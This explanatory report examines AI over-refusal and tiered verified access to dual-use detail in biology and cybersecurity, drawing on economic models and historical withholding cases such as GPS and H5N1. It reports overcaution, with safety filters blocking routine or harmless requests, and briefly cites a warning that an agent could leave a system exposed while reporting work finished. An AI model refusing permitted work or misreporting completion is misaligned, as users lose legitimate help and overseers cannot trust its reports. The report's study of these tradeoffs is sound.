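Most of the refusals came from the provider's safety filter, before the model could reason about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. When the filter blocks a task, rules on level of detail have no effect, because the model cannot offer a less specific answer.

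Whether each of these refusals was a mistake depends on the standard used. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, but that refusing them is stricter than the safeguards of the journals that published the methods. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) would have models refuse general users' requests for details of some virus-engineering methods and give those details to verified researchers. But they consider it an error to refuse high-level or commonly known information about a risky topic, which is what a less detailed answer normally contains.

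Safeguards also change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, when the model launched, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to an older and less capable one. After such a "fallback", a user may still get an answer, but from the weaker model. An August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and was meant to help most with everyday health questions and education. The percentage doesn't measure how many legitimate questions still fall back. If nearly all of them did before the update, about one in seven would afterward.

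### Over-refusal in security work

For computer defenders, the main evidence is still the competition data from Campbell and colleagues, in which three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of legitimate requests. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analyzing malicious software and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about analyzing logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% overall and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

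Explaining the purpose did not seem to help. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned the competition or the user's authority to do the work, and 11.6% for the rest. Defenders may have added such explanations more often to sensitive requests, which would explain part of the gap.

All these rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can also appear in an answer that warns about misuse and then helps in full. In a check on 200 answers, this method labeled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labeled 35%.

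Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's latest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because users may now have the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. The model can now give more detail, so someone repairing a program can learn where the flaw is without receiving a working attack. This helps defenders who only need to fix a flaw more than those who must prove it is exploitable before anyone will fix it.

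### Signs that a level is too coarse

A developer rarely finds out whether a user succeeded, so it must rely on indirect signs. One is that users keep asking for the same missing detail. This is ambiguous by itself, because a misuser would ask too. It means more when the people asking are known to be legitimate, or when most work in the field requires the detail. The sign is harder to interpret when a model withholds detail without saying so, because users who don't realize this will naturally try again.

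Another sign is that users switch to a different model. The biologist behind bede.im's September 2026 comparison concluded that researchers in areas that Anthropic's safeguards flag as risky need a backup model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the test question, and a colleague graded the other models' reports. The earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, mostly for well under a dollar each. This was one person's small test, with a single question that the grader had written, so the scores aren't enough to rank the models, but the prices illustrate how cheap switching can be.

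Unfinished work is the most direct sign, because it comes closest to measuring ΔL. Constantin reported that some Fable 5 users' sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks. Long tasks are more at risk, since a refusal at any step can end the task. If an agent needs ten answers in a row and each has an independent 5% chance of being refused, it will get all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

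A partial answer during such a task can be worse than a refusal if nothing marks it as partial. A person might notice the missing step, but an agent may continue without it. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to a break-in could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. A count of tasks reported as finished would record that as a success, so someone also has to check whether the work was done.

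## Deciding who gets which level

Giving everyone the same level of detail is the easiest rule to run, and nobody has to show identification, but a virologist gets the same answer as an anonymous stranger. A developer can instead let users choose a level, reserve detailed levels for people whose identity or purpose it has verified, or open those levels to a small group first and to more people later.

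### How a seller separates buyers

Letting users choose a level means offering them a menu of signals, and economists have mostly studied such menus as a way to make money. In *Markets for Information*, Bergemann and Bonatti (2018) describe a model they built with Alex Smolin, in which a data company sells a lender tests of a borrower's credit risk. The company does not know what the lender already believes about the borrower, so it does not know how much a test is worth to the lender.

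The numbers in this example are invented. A lender gains 1 from a right decision and nothing from a wrong one. Half of the lenders are optimists, who think a borrower has a 60% chance of being safe, and half are pessimists, who think the chance is 20%. A complete test identifies every safe borrower, while a partial test identifies half of the safe ones and gives no result for the other borrowers.

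| Chance of a right decision | No test | Partial test | Complete test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The seller can charge 0.4 for the complete test and 0.1 for the partial one. Assuming that indifferent lenders take the more expensive option, optimists buy the complete test and pessimists buy the partial one. The seller then earns 0.25 per lender on average. Selling only the complete test would earn at most 0.2 per lender, either by charging 0.2 and selling to everyone or by charging 0.4 and selling only to optimists.

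Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin found that the seller creates the cheaper product by withholding part of the data, and never gains by adding unbiased noise to it. With two states and two actions, a basic and a premium version are enough, however many kinds of buyer there are. In that case each buyer also makes only one kind of mistake, so the pessimists above still reject some safe borrowers but never lend to a risky one.

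The separation depends on the prices. If both tests were free, every lender would take the complete one.

### When asking adds nothing

A sender who can't charge for information can still ask people about themselves and tailor it to their replies. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, studied when this helps. In their model, a receiver decides whether to act, knowing her own cost of acting, r, but not the benefit, ω. Her payoff is ω − r if she acts and 0 if she doesn't. She may lie about r if that gets her better information.

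Under these assumptions the sender gains nothing by asking, as Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) argue in a working version of the paper. Each option on a menu gives the receiver a payoff that falls linearly as her cost rises. She picks the best option for her cost, so her payoff follows the upper edge of several lines, which is a convex curve. The curve must lie between her payoffs with no information and with full information. For example, if ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a receiver whose cost is 0.5 expects 0 with no information and 0.125 with full information. A single signal can produce any convex curve between those limits, and the sender's payoff depends only on the curve, so one signal for everybody does as well as any menu.

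The result holds only when the receiver has two actions, payoffs are linear in the state, and her cost is independent of the state. Kolotilin and colleagues show in the paper's supplement that with more than two actions, a sender who asks can generally achieve more than one who doesn't.

An owner deciding whether to call a locksmith has two actions, but someone deciding which key to try has several. Suppose each asker can learn either the metal or the size of the right key, on the ring with one large and one small key of each metal. A caretaker who already knows one property can ask for the other and identify the key, while a stranger who knows neither can narrow the choice to two keys at best. No single answer for everyone achieves both results, because naming only the metal helps just the caretakers who know the size identify the key, and naming both properties identifies it for the stranger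 too.

This menu separates people by what they know, so it works only while misusers know less than legitimate users. It also fails if the same person can ask twice.

### Why a claim needs a cost

Most menus of detail offer levels ranked from general to specific, and by Blackwell's theorem nobody does worse with the most specific one. Letting users choose their level therefore gives full detail to everyone who wants it. Asking them to tick a box that says "I am a defender" changes little, because someone who intends misuse can tick it too.

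Charging for detail may make things worse. A price selects the people who value the detail most, which is what a data seller wants. But if the detail is worth $1,000 to a legitimate researcher and $10,000 to a criminal, only the criminal would pay a fee of $2,000.

An access requirement is useful only if it burdens misusers more than legitimate users. An identity check might take $50 worth of a researcher's time. If a criminal faces a 20% chance that the record leads to a penalty he considers as bad as losing $100,000, the same check costs him the equivalent of $20,000 on average. This works only against people who fear identification. Someone with a stolen identity, or in a country that won't prosecute, faces a much smaller expected penalty.

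Imperfect checks can still make a large difference. Suppose one asker in 1,000 is a misuser, and a check passes 90% of legitimate users and 5% of misusers. The group that passes then has about 18,000 legitimate users for every misuser, up from 999 without the check. If legitimate users and misusers need the same detail, the harm per misuser, relative to the benefit per legitimate user, can be about 18 times larger before full detail stops being worth giving. A tick box passes everyone, so it leaves 999 legitimate users for every misuser.

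This example assumes that everyone applies. In practice, misusers may be more eager to apply than busy legitimate users, which would weaken the effect.

### Verified access in cybersecurity

Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities or detail that anonymous users do not get. It matters most to defenders who need the same detail as attackers. Many of them had been running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now both run programs with several tiers:

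| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What an approved user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity, intended use and account security | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification and access controls | Use specialized cyber models and develop exploits for authorized tests |
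| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Analyze malware, respond to incidents and confirm suspected flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional, authorized testing | Run penetration tests and develop exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Test critical systems such as power grids |

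OpenAI's program began early in 2026, and by April its highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. The Blue and Red tiers followed in August. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. After approval, the user or an administrator must still switch on the reduced safeguards. OpenAI forbids approved organizations from extending the access to their customers.

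OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests involving advanced attack techniques:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests outside the model, but that made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still declined. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change the result. We can't learn much about Blue from this test because Blue is meant for less sensitive work, such as analyzing malware or checking patches.

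Completing a request also doesn't necessarily help a defender. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a different OpenAI test, which asked models to find flaws and write reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The announcement gives no figure for misuse by approved users.

By November 2026, OpenAI was applying its standard safeguards to Blue members on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and reducing them only for Red members. A Blue member with a sensitive task therefore has to choose between a stronger model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less.

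Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved users can use Mythos. When Anthropic introduced them in September, Fable's safeguards sent requests for penetration testing and exploit development to the company's Opus models, while Mythos had more permissive safeguards. The same arrangement now applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

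Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took its current form in October 2026, an individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must document the organization's security program, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. These requirements check purpose as well as identity. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

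Some activities are off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion. Approved users may still be refused help with permitted work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives benchmark results for the newest model, including 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. These figures measure the model's ability, not how much the program helps its members or how well it keeps misusers out.

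### Verified access in biology

The biology programs focus on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations, which must show a research purpose that fits their institutional mission. They also need channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person to oversee access. They must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised scientific education.

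This tier covers OpenAI's general models. The company runs a separate program for GPT-Rosalind, its specialized life sciences model. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the model became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026. University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate academic plan, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

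Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Life sciences research questions from other users went to an Opus model.

Those other users seem to lose little on average. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But the benchmark covers scientific work in general, and someone whose work lies mostly in the restricted area could lose far more. The most direct evidence that these programs help would be refusal rates for biologists before and after approval, which neither OpenAI's application page nor Anthropic's announcement gives.

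### Levels that open over time

A developer can also give defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access through *Project Glasswing* to organizations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, arguing that other models would soon have similar abilities and the industry needed time to prepare.

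Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners and announced about 150 more in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was therefore choosing partners by how much good their repairs could do, as well as by whether it trusted them. It expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

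Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Repairs were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance counted only 97 confirmed patches, or about 6%. Many suspected flaws also needed checking first. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports that Anthropic's scan of open-source software found 6,202 suspected flaws that looked high or critical, and that reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings as real, 1,094 of them at those severities.

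Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The patch count dates from only about six weeks after the project's launch, so more repairs were probably on the way, and it excludes partners' repairs to their own software. But finding flaws faster does little to protect people when repairs can't keep up.

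For example, suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each one. He needs only one to get in, so his chance of success is about 63%. Repairing 6 of the 100 lowers it to 61%, repairing half lowers it to 39%, and repairing 90 lowers it to 10%.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a race between a bank and an attacker to find unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs whatever it finds, and the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability determines how hard it works during that time.

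Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even when the bank has early access. Stronger liability makes the bank search harder for flaws, but an attacker who expects flaws to disappear has a reason to hurry. The bank's extra spending on defense can then exceed the reduction in expected harm.

Early access weakens this effect, because the attacker can't respond while he is shut out. A longer head start therefore calls for liability that is at least as strong, and in Gans's main case a long enough one makes full liability best. But a head start also keeps everyone else waiting, so when wider access is very valuable, a shorter one with weaker liability can be better. Depending on these tradeoffs, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once. If AI makes both sides better at searching,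 staged access is best in more circumstances, though the head start need not be longer.

These results are theoretical and aren't based on measured costs. They hold for a particular kind of equilibrium and only when the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not apply to software that starts out with many exploitable flaws. The model also has only one defender, which repairs its own software. In Project Glasswing, the people who found flaws in open-source projects often had to wait for someone else to repair them, and making the finders liable wouldn't necessarily speed up the repairs.

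### Exclusion and privacy

Verification favors people who already have credentials. An independent researcher can get Daybreak Blue or Defense Access but can't apply for the tiers that allow exploit development, and OpenAI's biology tier does not accept individuals. Even a paid subscription and a security key may be expensive for someone in a poorer country. Location has also mattered. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. Blaze, who came from outside the lock trade, might have struggled to qualify for a program run by locksmiths.

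The companies have partly answered the objection about cost. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects such as disease surveillance, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic also lets a small testing firm without major accreditations qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. These measures help a laboratory with little money more than a talented person with no institution, and free credits do not lift restrictions on what the model will answer.

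Verification also gives a developer an excuse to leave the ordinary level too coarse. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton describes asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in a common programming tool's new configuration options. A filter blocked the request, and the error message pointed to the application form for verified access. Nobody should need to prove their identity for a question like that. A better ordinary level would help everyone who asks such questions, including those who never apply for verified access.

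Applicants give up some privacy. Depending on the verification method, Anthropic can store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the user's face, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Members of the cyber program must also generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The retained data could be sensitive, because a tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client has not fixed yet.

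One reply is that people who don't want extra detail can avoid these checks. Anthropic is also developing a system that keeps the monitored data on infrastructure the customer controls, and until it is ready, some customers can use the program without having their data retained. These arrangements protect companies better than individuals, who still have to hand over their documents.

### Stolen accounts and the power to decide

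A verified account is valuable to a thief, and a verified employee can turn malicious. Anthropic requires organizations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even Defense Access will require login methods that resist phishing. Capping the number of users in the higher tiers also helps. If each account had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of being stolen or misused, an organization with 75 accounts would have about a 7% chance of at least one such incident in a year, and one with 25 accounts about 2.5%. Monitoring has to catch what these controls miss. This is the strongest argument for retaining data, and it is why privacy and security conflict here.

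The companies also decide who counts as legitimate. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access without a refund in its "sole discretion", and Anthropic reserves a similar right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. That is a lot of power for a supplier to hold over researchers who depend on its tool, especially when it also profits from the customers it admits.

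Published criteria limit this power somewhat, because applicants can see what evidence to bring. Anthropic accepts several credentials that outside bodies award, so it does not make every judgment about competence itself. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access, but it also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. This sensibly directs scarce access to where it helps most, but it can count against a legitimate applicant whose work benefits only a few people.

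Government review can provide a check on a company's judgment, but governments have their own interests. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

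## Checking whether the withheld part stays withheld

Trusted access keeps detail from unapproved users only as long as they cannot get it elsewhere, and the same is true of any coarser answer. What readers can do with an answer depends on what else they have, including earlier answers, published work, other AI models and their own experience. A developer that judges each answer alone could approve several that together reveal the detail it meant to withhold.

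### How partial answers add up

Suppose a safe has a four-digit code, and someone gets one try at opening it. Each digit they learn cuts the number of possible codes by a factor of ten.

| Digits known | Possible codes | Chance of opening the safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

Each digit of a four-digit code gives the same amount of information, but the first adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of guessing the code in one try, and the last adds 90. A single digit is therefore nearly useless to someone who has none of the others, but it completes the code for someone who already has the other three.

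In some cases, no test of single answers would find a problem. Suppose two clerks each pick a number from 0 to 9 at random, and the safe's one-digit code is the last digit of the sum. Either number alone leaves all ten codes equally likely, so it doesn't help a thief, but anyone with both numbers can work out the code and open the safe.

Blackwell's ranking of the full answer above the coarse one still holds when the receiver combines each answer with their other knowledge. But that knowledge can close the gap between the two, in which case coarsening the answer provides no protection.

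Statisticians who publish figures about people face the same problem, because several harmless-looking tables can together identify one person. They have an exact way to keep count, differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. The publisher adds random noise to each release, so that any result is almost as likely with a given person's record in the data as without it. Formally, a release M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

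Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

When ε is 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.105 times as likely. The losses from separate releases add up because the ratios multiply. Ten releases with a loss of at most 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, so one person's record can make the combined results at most (e^0.1)¹⁰ = e¹, or about 2.72, times as likely.

Suppose a snoop thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person is in the data. One such release can raise that to at most 52.5%, and ten can raise it to 73%. After a hundred releases the limit is 99.995%, which is practically no protection. These are worst cases, and the snoop may learn much less. The limit on how far the odds can move holds whatever else the snoop knows, and someone giving coarse answers would like to be able to promise the same.

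Answers in words have no comparably agreed measure. One obstacle is that making an answer less detailed usually adds no random noise. A truthful locksmith who is asked what the right key is made of will say "brass" with probability 1 if it is brass and 0 if it is steel. The ratio is infinite, so the formula gives this vague answer the same unlimited loss as one that names the exact key. Counting the possibilities an answer rules out doesn't solve the problem either, because equal amounts of information can differ enormously in usefulness, as with the safe.

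What needs protecting is also harder to define in a dual-use answer than in a database, because it is an ability, which depends on the reader's skill, rather than one person's record. Releases are harder to count too, since a developer can count only its own answers, whereas the keeper of a database can count every release from it. Even a good measure would not remove the trade-off with usefulness. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that any defense that bounds the leakage of forbidden information also sacrifices some usefulness.

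### Five attempts to withhold detail

Without such a measure, the best evidence comes from cases where someone released part of a dual-use product or finding and withheld the rest.

| Case | Withheld part | From whom | For how long | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS signal | Accuracy | Everyone without a military receiver | 1990 to 2000, with a break of almost a year | Other sources restored the accuracy, and civilians wanted it |
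| Two H5N1 influenza papers | Experimental details | Everyone, because a plan to supply selected readers failed | About half a year | Officials came to see more benefit and less danger in full publication |
| Software flaws | Technical details | Everyone except the vendor and sometimes a few partners | Often 90 to 120 days | A patch, a deadline or a leak |
| DNA-screening study | Sensitive data and methods | Everyone except approved applicants | Since October 2025 | No fixed end |
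| Cryptographic weaknesses | Names of algorithms, methods and dates of discovery | The public, but not the US government | Since their discovery in 2026 | No announced end |

### Other sources, and the users who pay for them

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and gave civilians a less accurate signal. The Pentagon had long worried that adversaries might use the civilian signal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, so it deliberately added errors to the satellites' timing. This feature, called Selective Availability, left civilians with an accuracy of about 100 meters. Without it, they would have had an accuracy of about 30 meters, while military receivers had 21, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995).

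GPS receivers near each other had almost the same error, so it was easy to remove. A station at a known location could compare its true position with the one GPS gave, then broadcast a correction. The correction contained no information about a listener's location, and the degraded signal gave only a rough position, but combining them gave an accuracy of close to one meter.

By 1995 commercial services were broadcasting GPS corrections in most populated parts of the world. The Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were planning systems that would together cover the whole United States, so part of the government was spending money to undo another part's deliberate degradation of the signal. Russia was also completing GLONASS, a satellite system with no deliberate degradation.

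The Defense Department replied that adversaries would probably use the plain civilian signal, because corrections took more effort and skill, and that US forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council disagreed on both points. The stations were cheap and hard to find, and any enemy sophisticated enough to operate GPS-guided weapons could set one up or use a commercial service. Few adversaries could exploit a precise signal but not restore one, so what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" was almost empty. The council also pointed out that 100 meters was accurate enough to terrorize a city, so the coarse signal did not prevent that misuse.

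The US military sometimes needed the accuracy too. Spirent, which sells equipment for testing GPS receivers, reports a break in the degradation from August 1990 to July 1991, which included the Gulf War. The National Research Council explains that US forces did not have enough military receivers at the time. The rule therefore grouped some of the people it was meant to favor with the users meant to get the degraded signal.

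In its 1995 report, available from the National Academies, the council recommended setting the degradation to zero immediately. In March 1996 the government committed to ending the practice by 2006, and on 1 May 2000 Clinton announced that it would stop at midnight (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). He cited threat assessments that found the change would have minimal impact on national security, and said that the military could now deny the signal in a particular region instead. *Data From the First Week* reports that at a test station in Kentucky, 95% of measured positions fell within 45.0 meters of the center before the change and within 6.3 meters after it.

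Civilian demand mattered as much as the failing security argument. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the $8 billion market would double in three years. Many of these users had needed corrections only because of the degradation. The government had created a market for ways to restore the accuracy it withheld, and adversaries could use them too. The council also thought ending the degradation might forestall rival satellite systems.

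The degradation lasted ten years, although anyone could partly undo it, and may have hindered some less capable adversaries in that time. The sources do not show how many. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the feature, which made its promise to civilian users much more credible.

### When the people who need the detail cannot get it

The H5N1 dispute came closer to the problem of levels of detail, because the proposed solution was to publish a less detailed text. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Their laboratories had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research.

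NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) recounts that the board recommended publishing the conclusion that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but without the details that could enable direct misuse. The board wanted the conclusion known because the question had been uncertain and mattered for pandemic planning. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that, besides bioterrorism, the board feared full publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses and so make an accidental release more likely. Removing the methods does much less to reduce that second risk, because the headline finding alone may attract other laboratories.

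*Nature* and *Science* were preparing to print partial versions in March 2012. In February, however, experts at a World Health Organization meeting agreed that publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than publishing parts of them quickly (UN News, *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks*, 2012). According to a *Nature* editorial summarized by the health-policy organization KFF, participants concluded that redaction would be ineffective and that nobody could set up a system for sending the full papers to selected readers in time to be useful. They also learned that bird viruses already in circulation had some of the mutations, so part of the withheld information could also be obtained from those viruses.

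At the end of March the NSABB reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority had concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. It also expected the data to help countries watch for dangerous strains, and worried that the United States would damage international cooperation if it appeared to hide useful health information.

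The minority read the same manuscript and decided Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". It also thought the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a newly transmissible virus quickly enough. So 18 experts with the full text, a classified briefing and the scientists in the room still disagreed about how much the details would help someone misuse the research. A developer that relies on people or models to grade the danger of an answer from its text should expect similar disagreement.

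Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health, accepted the majority's advice in April. He wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that the information "must be shared with those who are poised to realize the benefits". The full papers appeared in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

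This doesn't prove that redaction fails, because nobody published the redacted versions. The manuscripts and the board's view of the danger also changed, so the board might have chosen full publication even if redaction had been practical. It still advised that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly pathogenic and transmissible. The plan to get the details to public-health workers and vaccine developers without giving them to everybody clearly failed. Both the majority and the minority called a mechanism for doing so a critical need.

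### A deadline or a gatekeeper

Software security researchers have more experience with withholding details. When they find a flaw, they usually tell the vendor privately and publish the technical details later, so that users can install a patch before attackers learn how the flaw works. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a typical schedule in 2021. A vendor gets 90 days to produce a patch, and if it meets the deadline, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the patch appears.

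In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier, less detailed announcement. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and product and gives the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details. People who depend on the product can prepare for a patch, and they know there is a date for releasing the rest of the information. The deadline also gives the vendor a reason to hurry that it would not have if the details could stay secret indefinitely.

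Even a short period of secrecy can fail. In mid-2017 researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Several teams had found the flaws independently. Programmers had to prepare defenses in the Linux operating system, whose code is public, and outsiders noticed the unusual changes and began to guess why they were being made. The companies announced the flaws six days early. The details had not been widely known for about seven months, which was long enough for much of the repair work, though many users still had no patch.

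This approach suits flaws that a vendor can repair. When no complete repair exists, a deadline would release the details while people were still exposed, so the withholding has to be open-ended and legitimate researchers need another way to get the details. Microsoft and its partners set up such access for a study of the software that companies use to screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

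A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening tools could miss some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Before publishing, the researchers spent months working with the tools' makers on patches, which greatly improved detection but did not make it complete. They published the general findings and left the sensitive data and methods with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

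IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants must identify themselves and explain their purpose, a committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. The arrangement also allows for declassifying material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another trusted body to take over if IBBIS closes.

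The NSABB wanted this kind of mechanism in 2012, and the researchers had it ready before publication instead of inventing it during a dispute. As long as the committee decides promptly and fairly, the mechanism relieves the pressure from legitimate users that did so much to end the withholding of GPS accuracy and the H5N1 details. Leaks and theft are a greater problem here than in trusted access to an AI model, because access to a copied file cannot be revoked.

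Better defenses can also make the withheld part less dangerous. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) gave four patched screening tools a harder test. Two handled it robustly without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Horvitz still considered it urgent to develop other screening methods, because AI design tools keep changing. If those tools advance faster than the patches, the 2025 data could matter less to a misuser than methods invented later, which no gatekeeper holds.

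### Independent discovery

At least two groups already know what Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their December 2026 cryptography announcement, because the two companies made the discovery separately within recent months. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the algorithms and methods, and also the exact timelines of the discoveries, which could help a rival estimate how much work it would need.

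Two independent discoveries in a short time suggest that others could follow. Suppose, for illustration, that five more groups could find the weaknesses and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none has succeeded is 74% after six months but only 16% after three years. The true figures are unknown, and the groups' chances are hardly independent if they all use similar models. But the example shows why the companies' decision to speed up their own migration, finishing critical systems first, matters at least as much as keeping the secret. Organizations that take several years to migrate will depend on the secret for much longer.

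The companies also say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards cover the tool that made the discovery, a source that did not exist in the GPS and H5N1 cases, but they cannot cover other laboratories' models.

Public hints add up here as well. The statement excludes the new post-quantum standards and says the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. None of this reveals a method, but each hint shortens the list of standards that could be affected, which helps defenders decide what to replace first and attackers decide where to look.

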